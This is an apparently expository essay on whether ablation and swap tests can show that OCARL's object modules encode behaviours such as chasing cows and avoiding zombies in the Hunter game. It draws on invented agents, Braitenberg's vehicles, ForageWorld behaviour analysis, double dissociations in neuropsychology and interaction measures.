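| Background module | The zombie's own features plus an unpredictable output | High |
| Zeros | The zombie's own features alone | Moderate |
| The module's average output | The zombie's own features plus what zombies have in common | Usually low |
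| The module's output from another scene | The zombie's own features plus details of a different zombie | Lowest, but the two parts may conflict |

Zeros are not a fully neutral replacement for a module's output. If the zombie module normally lowers feature 1 so that the head does not respond to zombies as it does to cows, zeros remove that correction, and the hunter may then walk towards the zombie.

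The average output keeps the signal that a zombie is present but removes anything the module computes about this particular zombie, such as its direction. Substituting it therefore tests something narrower than the other replacements do. The average may also be unlike any output the module really produces. For example, if a feature is 1 for zombies on the left and −1 for zombies on the right, the average is 0.

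An output from another scene is one the module really produced, but it can mislead the agent. The zombie's own features may indicate a zombie on the left while the borrowed output indicates one on the right. The agent might then run into a zombie it would have avoided with no output from the module at all. So a larger drop in return under this replacement would not mean that the module matters more.

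An experimenter could measure how far an ablation pushes the head outside its training range by recording the 32 pooled features during normal play, then counting how often the ablated agent's features fall outside their usual range. Yi and colleagues do not report such a check.

Undamaged parts may also work differently after an ablation. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, trained a network to swing up a pole on a moving cart and then clamped groups of 20 units in its first layer to zero. Clamping either of two groups made the agent fail. In both cases, the remaining units' activity related to the agent's actions differently than before. So a failure after an ablation may come partly from intact units working in unfamiliar conditions.

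### When an ablation changes nothing

Meyes and colleagues also found many ablations with no effect. Besides the swing-up task with the cart, they used a pendulum swing-up task without a cart and a balancing task in which the pole starts upright. They clamped 120 neighbouring units at a time in the 400-unit first layer, moving along it in steps of 10. In the balancing task, none of these ablations reduced the return, and even removing half of the layer generally made no difference. In the swing-up tasks, some ablations raised the return.

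They suggest that some ablations may have had no effect because the network had more units than it needed, so some contributed nothing, or because other units carried the same information (redundancy). Where the return rose, they suspect that some units had been interfering with others.

Redundancy can make single ablations misleading. Suppose two units both indicate that the pole is leaning left, and the rest of the network needs only one of them. Removing either unit alone has no effect, but removing both makes the pole fall. An experimenter who tests one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters.

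Returns in OCARL stayed the same because the disabled modules were idle. Meyes and colleagues studied ordinary networks without routing, where no rule keeps a unit idle for a whole task, so an ablation that had no effect was a real finding about those networks.

If the residual connection and the hunter module supply much of what the cow module computes, the 41% drop with cows from disabling the cow module alone understates what that module does in the intact agent. Disabling the cow and hunter modules separately and then together would test for redundancy between them. If the drop from disabling both is much larger than the two separate drops combined, each module can partly compensate for the other.

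Like Yi and colleagues, Meyes and colleagues locate a skill by the return lost after damage to the network. Damage to the first layer mainly hurt the two swing-up tasks, and damage to the second mainly hurt the two tasks with a cart. They infer that the first layer represents how to swing up the pole and the second how to control the cart. A further weakness of this inference is that they trained a separate agent for each task and so compared layers across different networks.

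### Missing controls

Running the ablation on the mixed board would replace the two guaranteed results with informative ones. On that board, the zombie module is in use while the hunter chases cows, so disabling it could disrupt the chase. But a hunter without its zombie module would probably die early and catch fewer cows for that reason alone, so counting the cows caught would not be enough. The experimenter could make the zombies harmless during the test, or look only at how the hunter moves towards cows while it is alive.

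The mixed board is also the only one where disabling both modules would add information. On a board of zombies the cow module is idle, so disabling both has the same effect as disabling the zombie module. With both creatures present, disabling both would show how well the hunter can play using only the other modules and the shared parts. If it still chased cows and fled from zombies, the rule for this behaviour could not be in the two modules alone.

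Another control would measure how much any foreign output disturbs the agent. The experimenter could substitute an untrained module, with the same layers but random parameters, and compare the drop in return with the drop caused by the background module. If several random modules lowered the return about as much as the background module did, the choice of replacement would matter less.

Disabling the wall module would be an even simpler check, because nobody would expect that module to encode zombie avoidance, and walls remain when the cows or zombies are removed. If the return with zombies also fell to around 1, the original drop would not be specific to the zombie module. If the return stayed near 8, the case for a special role of the zombie module would be stronger. A swap test, which puts the cow module in the zombie module's place, would be more informative because it bears directly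 on what a module encodes.

The most useful addition would be a record of what the hunter does. For avoidance, one could measure the change in distance to the nearest zombie at each step:

$$\Delta d_t = d_{t+1} - d_t$$

A hunter that avoids zombies should, on average, move away from a zombie that is close, after allowing for the zombie's own movement. One could measure shooting by counting the shots that hit a zombie. These two measures would distinguish the three invented agents that all have a return of 1.17.

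*Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) measured how ablation changed the actions of a robot that had to guide a metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. The researchers divided the second-to-last layer of the robot's network into ten groups of neurons, set one group at a time to zero, and compared the network's chosen movements with those of the intact network on the same images. Each ablation shifted the movements in a single direction regardless of the image, but only a few shifts were large. No single group was essential for any movement.

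Return alone could easily have been misleading here. A robot with a constant pull to the right does badly on wires that bend left, and an experimenter who saw only the scores might conclude that the missing group encoded left turns. The hunter's low return with zombies could have a similar cause, such as a tendency to walk in one direction wherever the zombies are. Using the same images for both networks also helps because the damaged agent faces the same situations as the intact one, whereas in a full episode its early mistakes take it to different positions.

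It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the module test, with or without these controls. Yi and colleagues used Hunter again in 2023 to study how a trained agent handles unfamiliar pictures, but they did not disable any modules. *Relational Object-Centric Actor-Critic* (2023) mentions OCARL when discussing comparison methods, but its experiments involve navigation and reaching for objects. The evidence therefore comes from one set of 12 agents, trained and tested by the group that designed them.

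## What it means for a module to encode a behaviour

Yi and colleagues write that each behaviour pattern is "encoded in" a module, but they don't define the phrase. For the zombie module and avoidance, it could mean any of four things, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Necessity: without the module, the hunter no longer avoids zombies.
2. Selection: the module's output determines whether the hunter avoids an object or treats it in some other way.
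3. Computation: the module's output already favours particular actions, such as stepping away, and the head only has to choose among them.
4. Transfer: the module makes another agent avoid zombies, even if that agent has never learned to avoid anything.

An ablation can support only the claim that a module is necessary for a behaviour, which is weak evidence that the module encodes it. The convolutional encoder is also necessary, since a hunter without one can't respond to zombies at all. We would normally rule out the encoder because damaging it harms everything the agent does, whereas damaging the zombie module harms only play against zombies. In OCARL, however, the routing guarantees that any harm from damaging the zombie module is limited to play against zombies, so the contrast is little evidence of what the module learned.

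The order of the list is only approximate. A module's output may determine how the hunter treats an object even though the hunter can manage without the module, because other parts then supply the same information. A module may also compute action preferences but fail to transfer to another agent, because two OCARL agents trained from different seeds have different encoders and heads, and feature 7 need not mean the same thing in both. A failed transplant is therefore only weak evidence that a module doesn't encode a behaviour, though a successful one would be strong evidence that it does.

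### Two agents with the same ablation table

Two invented agents show that an ablation reveals little beyond whether a module is necessary for a behaviour. In both examples, the hunter stands in a corridor with cows and zombies to its left or right, and it can step left, step right or shoot. Each module receives the direction of one object. The agents have no attention or residual connection, and they add up the modules' outputs, whereas OCARL takes the maximum. A softmax then turns the scores for the three actions into probabilities.

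In agent A, each module outputs the three scores directly. In agent B, each module outputs only a list of four numbers giving the object's identity and location, and the shared head looks up the scores.

| Object | Module output in A (left, right, shoot) | Module output in B (cow left, cow right, zombie left, zombie right) | Scores that B's head assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on the left | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
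| Cow on the right | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Zombie on the left | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Zombie on the right | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 2) |

With a single zombie on the left, both agents shoot with probability 0.67, step right with probability 0.24 and step left with probability 0.09. They also agree on every other board. Let $p(o)$ be the three scores for object $o$, $e(o)$ the list of four numbers, and $W$ the table in B's head, so that $W e(o) = p(o)$. Then

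$$\underbrace{\sum_o p(o)}_{\text{agent A}} \;=\; \sum_o W e(o) \;=\; \underbrace{W \sum_o e(o)}_{\text{agent B}}$$

If we replace each hunter's zombie module with a background module that outputs zeros, zombies no longer add anything to the sum, and both hunters act as if the zombies weren't there. Their action probabilities match in every position, so their expected returns match on boards with zombies, cows or both, and the two ablation tables would differ only by chance.

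The two damaged hunters take the same actions with the same probabilities, so filming them wouldn't reveal that they have lost different abilities. Agent A has lost its response to zombies, whereas agent B can no longer recognise them. B's head still contains the whole rule for dealing with zombies, and if an experimenter set the third of the head's four inputs to 1, B would again retreat and shoot.

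OCARL may not be a pure case of agent B. Its category loss trains the encoder to represent what each cell contains, so the zombie module's input should already indicate a zombie. A module that only repeated this would add nothing. But the module could add the zombie's direction relative to the hunter and still leave the head to determine the response.

### The swap test

In a swap test, the zombie's features go through the cow module and nothing else changes. In OCARL's routing equation, $f_{cow}$ replaces $f_{zombie}$ for every cell labelled "zombie". Yi and colleagues do not report such a test.

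If the hunter chases the zombie, the result supports selection, because the hunter treats the same object differently when a different module processes it. This is better evidence than an ablation can provide, since a malfunctioning network is unlikely to produce a well-directed chase by accident. The experimenter would still have to check that the hunter is pursuing the zombie and that the gap isn't closing because the zombie is approaching.

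If the hunter still avoids the zombie, its choice of behaviour doesn't depend on which of the two modules processes the object. The modules may have learned the same function, such as locating whatever they receive, while the residual connection passes the object's identity to the head. Alternatively, the cow module may respond differently to zombies, because its input includes the zombie's appearance.

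Incoherent action would be the least informative result, because the cow module, like the background module in the ablation, may produce unusual output when given a zombie, which it was not trained to process. An experimenter could reduce this risk by recording the cow module's output for a real cow in the same position and pasting it into the zombie's cell, but that output might conflict with the zombie's own features in the residual connection. Replacing those features too would make the test trivial, because the head would then receive almost the same input as when a cow stands there.

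The reverse swap, with cows going through the zombie module, may be more convincing. Damage might explain why a hunter walks into zombies, but it doesn't as easily explain why one backs away from harmless cows on either side and shoots at them.

Neither version distinguishes between the two invented agents. With a zombie on the left, the cow module in agent A outputs (2, 0, 0), and the one in agent B outputs (1, 0, 0, 0), which the head turns into (2, 0, 0). Both agents therefore step towards the zombie with probability 0.79. A chase would support the claim that the module's output selects the behaviour, but it would not show whether the module or the head computes the actions.

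### Tests that can tell the two agents apart

One approach is to look for action preferences in the module's output by training a decoder, a simple model that predicts the agent's action scores from the module's numbers. But a decoder trained on all objects succeeds with both agents. For agent B, it only has to learn the table $W$, and it then performs the head's computation itself.

It is more useful to train a decoder on cows alone and then test it on zombies. In agent A, the decoder learns from cows that the first number favours left and the second favours right. Given (0, 1, 2) for a zombie on the left, it correctly predicts a preference for right over left. In agent B, the third and fourth numbers are always zero for cows, so a decoder that keeps unneeded weights at zero ignores them and predicts no preference for zombies. Success across categories therefore indicates that the modules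 share a code for actions. The test can't cover shooting, because the agents never shoot at cows.

Another approach is to change the rewards and retrain only the head. If the modules represent only what is where, the head should be able to learn any new response. If they output preferences, the head may be unable to override them.

Whether changing the rewards is a good test depends on which ones change. Reversing all of them, so that the hunter must catch zombies and must avoid and shoot cows, doesn't work, because Agent A's head can produce the new behaviour while the modules still output the old preferences. The head can use its second input as the score for left and its first as the score for right. For shooting, it can add the first two inputs and subtract the third. This gives the right response to all four objects.

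Reversing the rewards for zombies alone does work. Suppose that the hunter should now chase zombies and cows alike. Agent B's head needs two new rows in its table. For agent A, let the head consist of one linear layer, and let its score for left minus its score for right be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b$, where the $x$'s are the three numbers it receives. To chase cows on both sides, it needs

$$2w_1 + b > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 2w_2 + b < 0, \quad\text{so } w_1 > w_2$$

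To chase zombies on both sides, it needs

$$w_2 + 2w_3 + b > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w_1 + 2w_3 + b < 0, \quad\text{so } w_2 > w_1$$

No weights satisfy both. However long it trains, a linear head can't make agent A chase both kinds of creature.

A head with a hidden layer can learn to swap left and right whenever the third number is high, because that number is above zero only for zombies. The object can still be identified from the modules' output, even though the purpose of that output is to favour actions. With this kind of head, both agents pass the test and might differ only in how quickly they learn.

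An experimenter could get around this by fitting a new linear head to any agent, whatever head it had before. As a control, the new head should first learn the original game under the original rewards, to show that a linear layer can use the modules' output. If it succeeds, but then fails when only the zombie rewards change, the failure suggests that the modules encode preferences. The experimenter would also need to cut OCARL's residual connection or hold it constant during retraining. Otherwise, the head could bypass the module by learning the new response from the zombie's own features.

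### The unknown depth of OCARL's head

Yi and colleagues give the size of most parts of their agent but not the depth of the shared head, which can't be inferred from related designs. The agent in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which also uses attention followed by max pooling, sends the pooled features through four fully connected layers, each with a nonlinearity, before a final linear layer. But Yi and colleagues built their training code on the Tianshou software library, whose standard policy network adds a single linear layer by default. Their released code should show whether OCARL kept that default.

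The head's depth limits how much of the response it can compute. Suppose a module output two separate numbers, one for "zombie rather than cow" and one for "left rather than right". The hunter should step left for a cow on the left or a zombie on the right, and right in the other two cases. This is the exclusive-or pattern, which no weighted sum can reproduce. With a linear head, earlier parts of the network would therefore have to combine the two facts, for instance into a number that is high only for zombies on the left. A head with four nonlinear layers could combine them itself.

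If OCARL's head is linear, its modules probably do more than name and locate objects separately. That would make Yi and colleagues' claim more plausible but wouldn't prove it, because agent B's head is also linear.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

Words such as "chase" and "avoid" describe what a whole hunter does in its surroundings, but people easily apply them to a part inside it. Valentino Braitenberg explored this tendency in his 1984 book *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology*, a series of thought experiments about very simple machines.

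Two of Braitenberg's vehicles have a light sensor and a motor on each side. The more light a sensor receives, the faster its motor runs. In one vehicle, each sensor drives the motor on its own side, so a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel and the vehicle turns away. In the other, the wires cross, so the same lamp speeds up the right wheel and the vehicle turns towards the lamp and runs into it. He calls the vehicle with straight wires a coward and the one with crossed wires aggressive.

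Both vehicles have the same sensors, and exchanging them changes nothing, so the cowardice isn't in the sensors. But a coward without sensors no longer turns away from lamps, so the sensors are necessary for avoidance. They don't select or compute it, and moving them to another vehicle doesn't transfer it.

Removing only the left sensor cuts power to the left wheel, so the vehicle pivots left whenever the right sensor detects light. It turns away from a lamp on its right but towards one on its left. An experimenter who tested it only with lamps on the left might wrongly conclude that the missing sensor had encoded fear and had been holding back aggression.

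Braitenberg's "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", as the web page *Braitenberg Vehicles* explains it, is that guessing a machine's internal structure from its behaviour is much harder than building a structure that produces the behaviour. Agents A and B are a good example, because a four-row table is enough to build either, but we could not tell them apart however long we watched them play. The vehicles also suggest that a behaviour may be encoded in the entire circuit rather than in any smaller part of it.

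### What to record besides return

Before asking where a behaviour is encoded, an experimenter needs to know that the agent has it. Return does not always show this. On Hunter's board of zombies, a hunter that stands still and shoots every zombie from a distance gets a return of 9. The intact agents' average return of more than 8 therefore shows that they kill zombies reliably, but it is only indirect evidence that they avoid zombies.

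Direct measures of behaviour are easy to collect in a simulated game:

| Behaviour | What to record | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing | Change in distance to the nearest cow | A wall may force a detour |
| Avoiding | Change in distance to the nearest zombie, and time spent within two squares of one | A hunter may stay far away without trying, or have killed every zombie |
| Shooting | Share of steps with a zombie in the line of fire on which the hunter shoots | A hunter that shoots constantly scores well, so shots at nothing also need counting |

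For changes in distance, it helps to remove the creature's own movement. Let $h_t$ and $z_t$ be the positions of the hunter and the zombie at time $t$, and $d$ the distance between two positions. The part of the change that is due to the hunter is

$$\delta_t = d(h_{t+1}, z_t) - d(h_t, z_t)$$

Suppose a zombie two squares to the hunter's left steps closer while the hunter steps right. The distance stays at 2, so the raw change of 0 would make the hunter seem indifferent to the zombie. But $\delta_t = 3 - 2 = 1$, which correctly identifies the hunter's step as a retreat.

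An agent's behaviour can be recorded in much more detail. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used methods from the study of animals to examine agents in ForageWorld, a survival game they built. The agent lives on a 96 by 96 grid with cows, lakes and predators, and sees only the nearest 9 by 11 squares. It earns the full reward at each step if its health, food, water and energy are all above half of their maximum. Agents with food levels of 6 and 9 out of 10 can therefore earn the same reward, even if one lets its food run low and the other eats at every opportunity.

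The researchers logged more than 30 variables at every step, including the distances to the nearest cow and the nearest predators, the number of predators killed and the action taken. They sorted short stretches of movement by step length and turning angle, without giving the sorting program labels for what the agent was doing. They found three patterns, including short-range movement, which tended to occur near food, and mid-range movement, which often coincided with predators. They interpret the mid-range movement as evading or scanning.

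Modelling how agents chose which food patch to return to revealed preferences that a curve of average reward does not show. Across 7,978 decisions, the five agents preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and they tended to avoid patches where they had met more predators.

Agents that could see only ahead performed about as well by the end of training as agents with an all-round view, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the two groups behaved very differently despite this. They found that the agents with a forward view began exploring far from their starting point earlier in training. Their behavioural data for these agents cover only the early and middle parts of training, so we can't tell how much the two groups' behaviour differed by the end.

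How much a score reveals about an agent's behaviour depends on the game. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, an essay on the same project, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) accept that a high score in Pong shows that an agent can return the ball, because there is only one way to score well. They argue that this inference does not hold when many strategies are good enough. Hunter is closer to Pong than to ForageWorld, but even "avoid and shoot" allows several strategies.

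A simple version of the patch-choice model would suit Hunter. Restrict it to steps on which the hunter moves left or right, and fit

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = \beta_0 + \beta_{cow}\,x_{cow} + \beta_{zombie}\,x_{zombie}$$

where $x_{cow}$ is 1 if the nearest cow is on the left, −1 if it is on the right and 0 if there is none, and likewise for zombies. A positive coefficient means approach and a negative one means avoidance. With at most one creature of each kind on the board, both invented agents have $\beta_{cow} = 2$ and $\beta_{zombie} = -1$. Disabling the zombie module changes $\beta_{zombie}$ to 0, and sending zombies through the cow module changes it to 2. The model would thus turn "chased", "avoided" and "incoherent" into numbers, with error bars. It still can't separate agent A from agent B, whose coefficients are the same throughout.

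Simmons-Edler and colleagues also found that a linear decoder could use the network's internal state to predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance, which they take as a sign of planning. But an agent that follows regular routes might also be predictable without planning. The decoder's accuracy fell to chance when they removed an extra training objective that required the agent to estimate its own position. Similarly, if a decoder could read "zombie" from the features of an OCARL agent, the main reason might be that Yi and colleagues had used a category loss to train the encoder to represent it.

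### When categories and behaviours don't match

The discussion so far has assumed that each category calls for one behaviour. The ghosts in Pac-Man are an exception. A ghost normally kills the player on contact, but after the player eats a power pellet, the ghosts turn blue for a few seconds and the player can eat them.

An agent that sorts objects by appearance, as OCARL does, might put blue ghosts in their own category. One module could then be associated with fleeing and another with chasing, even though the objects are the same ghosts. If a designer instead put all ghosts in one category, a single module would process them whether or not they were blue. Disabling it could ruin both fleeing and chasing, and it would be wrong to say that the module encodes fleeing. At most, it would encode the rule "flee from ghosts unless they are blue".

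The agent's own condition can also change its behaviour. Agents trained in ForageWorld ate only about once every 95 steps, and their food level was one of the better predictors of when they switched between patterns of movement. A hungry agent probably responds to a cow differently than a full one does. A claim that a module encodes a behaviour therefore has to include the conditions under which the agent shows that behaviour.

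Hunter's "avoid and shoot" has the opposite problem because it puts two behaviours under one name. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained some agents that could not damage predators. These agents moved similarly to agents that could, and survived about as long. The researchers conclude that the agents mainly evade predators and do not depend on fighting them. The comparison shows that agents can survive without fighting, but it does not show how much the armed agents relied on fighting. Hunter's rewards, by contrast, favour killing.

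The two behaviours could also arise in different parts of one network. A zombie module might output a preference for shooting and the zombie's direction, while the head produces the retreat. Disabling the module would then remove both behaviours, as it does in agents A and B. A swap test might produce a hunter that walks up to the zombie while still shooting at it. This result would seem incoherent to an experimenter who recorded only "avoid and shoot", but one who recorded steps and shots separately could conclude that the module's output selects the movement but not the shooting.

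A cow beside a zombie is even harder to handle, because the right response to the cow depends on another object. If both are on the left, the scores in agents A and B add up to (2, 1, 2). The hunter steps towards the pair with probability 0.42, although it would do better to shoot or retreat first. OCARL's attention step can help by giving the cow module information about the zombie, so that the module can stop favouring a step towards the cow. If it output (0, 0, 0) for a cow beside a zombie, the total would be (0, 1, 2), and the probability of stepping towards the pair would fall to 0.09.

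The cow module would then contribute to avoiding zombies as well as to chasing cows. Ablating it on a board with only cows could not reveal this, because the module would affect avoidance only when a zombie was present.

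## When two behaviours are separable

Chasing and avoiding are separable if an engineer can remove or change either one without altering the other, even on boards that call for both, such as when a hunter has a cow and a zombie on the same side. The ablation test by Yi and colleagues did not address this, because each of its boards held only one kind of creature. Researchers who study brain injuries have long used the same reasoning as that test.

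### Dissociations after brain injury

A dissociation is a result in which damage to one part harms one task and spares another. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the argument from such results to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Teuber argued in 1955 that even if patients with this damage could still tell things apart by touch, this would not prove that the temporal lobes specialise in vision. Both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes, with sight being the more easily damaged. He therefore asked for a double dissociation, in which damage somewhere else harms touch and spares sight, and called it "what is needed for conclusive proof".

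Two patients with memory problems are a well-known example of separable behaviours. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits but could not store new events in long-term memory. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material normally. According to the leading theory of the 1960s, memories reached long-term storage by way of short-term memory, so KF's injury should have impaired his long-term learning too. Together, the two cases favoured a theory with a separate route into long-term memory.

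Tim Shallice pointed out in 1988 that some double dissociations come from a single system with different amounts of damage. In an invented example, mild damage to a system that performs two tasks leaves one patient at 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, while severe damage leaves another at 20% and 40%. The first patient does better on task 1 than on task 2 and the second does the reverse, but the second is worse than the first at both. Shallice's stricter pattern requires each patient to outperform the other on one task, which a single system cannot produce if damage only makes it worse.

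OCARL's results meet this stricter requirement. With only zombies present, agents scored 8.32 without a cow module and 1.17 without a zombie module. With only cows present, they scored 4.90 without a cow module and 8.13 without a zombie module. Different amounts of damage to one system can't explain this reversal, but the routing explains the two high scores, since a module that receives no cells can't affect the return.

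### Double dissociations without modules

The main objection to Teuber's argument is that damage can produce double dissociations in networks that have no module for either task. David Plaut's 1995 study of a network that reads words aloud is the standard example.

Bullinaria (2005) describes the network in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. It has 32 input units for letters, a hidden layer of 10 units, 98 units for features of meaning, another hidden layer of 10, and 61 units for speech sounds. Ten further "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units and turn an initial, approximate meaning for a word into the exact one. Plaut trained the network on 40 words, and the concrete words had more features of meaning than the abstract ones.

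Removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the hidden layer badly damaged the reading of abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units harmed the reading of concrete words more. Yet all the connections help process both kinds of word. Concrete words have richer meanings, so they make more use of the clean-up units, which can often repair a poor first guess. Abstract words therefore depend more on the first guess being right.

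Shallice had given a simpler example, in which one patient can see at 9 degrees from the centre of the visual field but not at 15, and another can see at 15 but not at 9. This is a double dissociation, but nobody would conclude that the brain has one module for 9 degrees and another for 15. Dunn and Kirsner, also in 1988, showed that the inference from double dissociations to modules cannot be justified in general.

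Random damage to a single network can produce a double dissociation. Plunkett and Bandelow (2006) trained a network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 copies of it and removed a random 1% of the connections from each. They counted an ability as intact at 95% or more of its original level and as impaired at 50% or less. Regular verbs were intact and irregular verbs impaired in 126 copies, and one copy showed the reverse. Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that such cases are the tails of a bell curve, and that anyone who examines enough damaged networks will find them.

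Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result but thinks the disagreement is over the word "module". The two damaged places do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and the lesions revealed that difference. He also argues that in a small network, single units can contribute so much to the output that they act as modules themselves. When he and Nick Chater enlarged their networks, the apparent double dissociations became single ones, in which regular items survived damage better than irregular items. He warns that avoiding the problem may take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needs. But he also found that general damage can produce a strong double dissociation even in a large network without modules, if the irregular items are much more frequent in training than the regular ones.

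Davies defends the method differently. He argues that neuropsychologists never needed a double dissociation to prove anything, only to favour one explanation over another. Let $M$ be the hypothesis of two separate routes, $S$ the hypothesis of a single route, and $D$ the double dissociation. Then

$$\frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid M)}{P(D \mid S)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(S)}$$

Plunkett and Bandelow's counts imply that two randomly damaged copies of a single-route network form a double dissociation with probability $2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720}$, or about 1.3 in a million. If damaged two-route networks form double dissociations more often, a double dissociation is evidence for two routes, though other evidence may outweigh it. Chater likewise thinks each case has to be judged on its merits.

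This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't help much with OCARL. Neuropsychologists use double dissociations to find out whether a brain has separate parts, but OCARL's parts are already visible in its code. The open question is whether the modules encode responses or only locate objects. The two unchanged returns are equally probable under both hypotheses, so they cancel out of the ratio. The two drops don't favour either hypothesis, because agents A and B, one of each type, would show exactly the same drops. Evidence about separability must come from situations involving both creatures.

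### An interaction measure

On a board with cows and zombies, an experimenter can test four versions of the agent: with both modules on, with either one off, and with both off. Let $Y_{cz}$ be some measure of what the agent does, where $c$ is 1 if the cow module is on and 0 if it is off, and $z$ is the same for the zombie module. The interaction is

$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

$I$ can be rearranged as $(Y_{11} - Y_{10}) - (Y_{01} - Y_{00})$, which is the effect of the zombie module when the cow module is on, minus its effect when the cow module is off. If $I$ is zero, the zombie module has the same effect in both cases.

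The numbers in the following example are invented. "Approach" is the average number of squares that the hunter's own step brings it closer to the nearest cow, and "retreat" is the average number of squares it moves away from a nearby zombie.

| Cow module | Zombie module | Approach to cows | Retreat from zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| On | Off | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Off | On | 0.20 | 0.50 |
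| Off | Off | 0.15 | 0.05 |

For retreat, $I = 0.50 - 0.05 - 0.50 + 0.05 = 0$, and the cow module has no effect whether the zombie module is on or off. For approach, $I = 0.60 - 0.45 - 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.10$. Disabling the zombie module reduces approach by 0.15 when the cow module is on, but by only 0.05 when it is off. An engineer could therefore remove the cow module without affecting how this hunter avoids zombies, but removing the zombie module would also reduce approach.

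When $Y$ measures a single behaviour, two behaviours are separable only if the other behaviour's module has no effect on $Y$. Zero interaction is not enough, because a module can have the same non-zero effect whether or not the other module is disabled. If the last value for approach were 0.05 instead of 0.15, $I$ would be zero, but disabling the zombie module would still reduce approach by 0.15 in both cases.

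Some measures reflect both behaviours at once, such as the probability of stepping left when there is a cow and a zombie on the left. The interaction then depends on the scale. Agent A adds up its modules' scores, so its modules are as separate as they could be. Replacing a module's output with zeros gives:

| Modules on | Scores (left, right, shoot) | Score for left minus right | Probability of left |
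|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (2, 1, 2) | 1 | 0.42 |
| Cow only | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.79 |
| Zombie only | (0, 1, 2) | −1 | 0.09 |
| Neither | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.33 |

For the difference in scores, $I = 1 - 2 - (-1) + 0 = 0$. For the probabilities, $I = 0.42 - 0.79 - 0.09 + 0.33$, which is about −0.12 when computed from the unrounded values. The softmax causes this interaction by making the actions' probabilities sum to 1. An experimenter who looked only at probabilities would conclude that the modules of agent A interfere with each other. The difference between two actions' scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is easy to recover from any agent's action probabilities.

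All four versions should also receive the same recorded positions, as Lillian and colleagues gave the robot's intact and damaged networks the same images.

### How return creates an interaction

Return is a poor choice for $Y$, because it can show a large interaction even if the behaviours are completely separate. Take a board with one cow and one zombie, and ignore death for now. Let $p$ be the probability that the hunter catches the cow and $q$ the probability that it kills the zombie. Suppose that $p$ depends only on the cow module, that $q$ depends only on the zombie module, and that the two events are independent. With the bonus of 5 for clearing the board, the expected return is

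$$p + q + 5pq$$

The first two terms add up without any interaction, but the bonus is a product. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of catching the cow with the cow module on and off, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the same for the zombie, then

$$I = 5\,(p_1 - p_0)(q_1 - q_0)$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cow module raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 and the zombie module raises $q$ from 0.3 to 0.9. The expected return is 5.85 with both modules on, 2.55 with only the cow module on, 3.65 with only the zombie module on, and 1.55 with neither. The interaction is $5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 1.2$, and all of it comes from the bonus. With one module off, the hunter earns the bonus less often, so disabling the other module lowers the return by less than it would if the first were still on.

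Death has a similar effect, because a hunter that dies loses the reward from the remaining cows. If the hunter has probability $s$ of surviving until it can reach the cow, its expected reward from the cow is $sp$ instead of $p$. The zombie module raises $s$ from 0.40 to 0.95, which adds an interaction of $0.55 \times 0.4 = 0.22$ to the reward from the cow.

These distortions can also hide a real interaction. If the cow and zombie modules can partly stand in for each other, disabling both causes a larger loss than the two separate losses combined, and $I$ is negative. The bonus and the risk of death raise $I$ and could cancel this effect, so that an agent with heavily overlapping modules would appear to have separable behaviours.

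The returns that Yi and colleagues published can't be used to calculate a meaningful interaction. On a board with one kind of creature, one of the two modules is idle, so $I$ is zero whatever the agent has learned.

### Where chasing and avoiding can interfere in OCARL

OCARL mixes information about different creatures in the attention step before its modules and in the max pooling after them.

Because of attention, the cow module's output for a cow can depend on zombies elsewhere on the board. The four-condition test cannot detect this, because attention comes before the modules, so disabling the zombie module at a given position doesn't change the cow module's input or output. An experimenter would have to remove the zombie itself and record how the cow module's output changes. Some of that change may come from the convolutional encoder when the two creatures are close together. Blocking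 the attention weights between their cells would then show how much of it is due to attention.

Pooling causes interference of a different kind. A high value from a zombie can hide a lower one from a cow, because the head receives only the maximum. Suppose that a feature is 0.8 in the cow's cell with the cow module on and 0.2 with it off, and that it is 1.3 in the zombie's cell with the zombie module on and 0.4 with it off. If no other cell has a higher value, the head receives:

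| Modules on | Maximum | Sum, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Cow only | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Zombie only | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.6 |

For the sum, $I = 2.1 - 1.2 - 1.5 + 0.6 = 0$. For the maximum, $I = 1.3 - 0.8 - 1.3 + 0.4 = -0.4$, because the cow module affects this feature only when the zombie module is off.

Training could prevent such collisions by reserving some of the 32 features for cows and others for zombies. For example, if only cows produce high values for features 1 to 10, a zombie can't hide those values. The architecture doesn't enforce this separation, but it is easy to check for by recording which category supplies the maximum for each feature during normal play.

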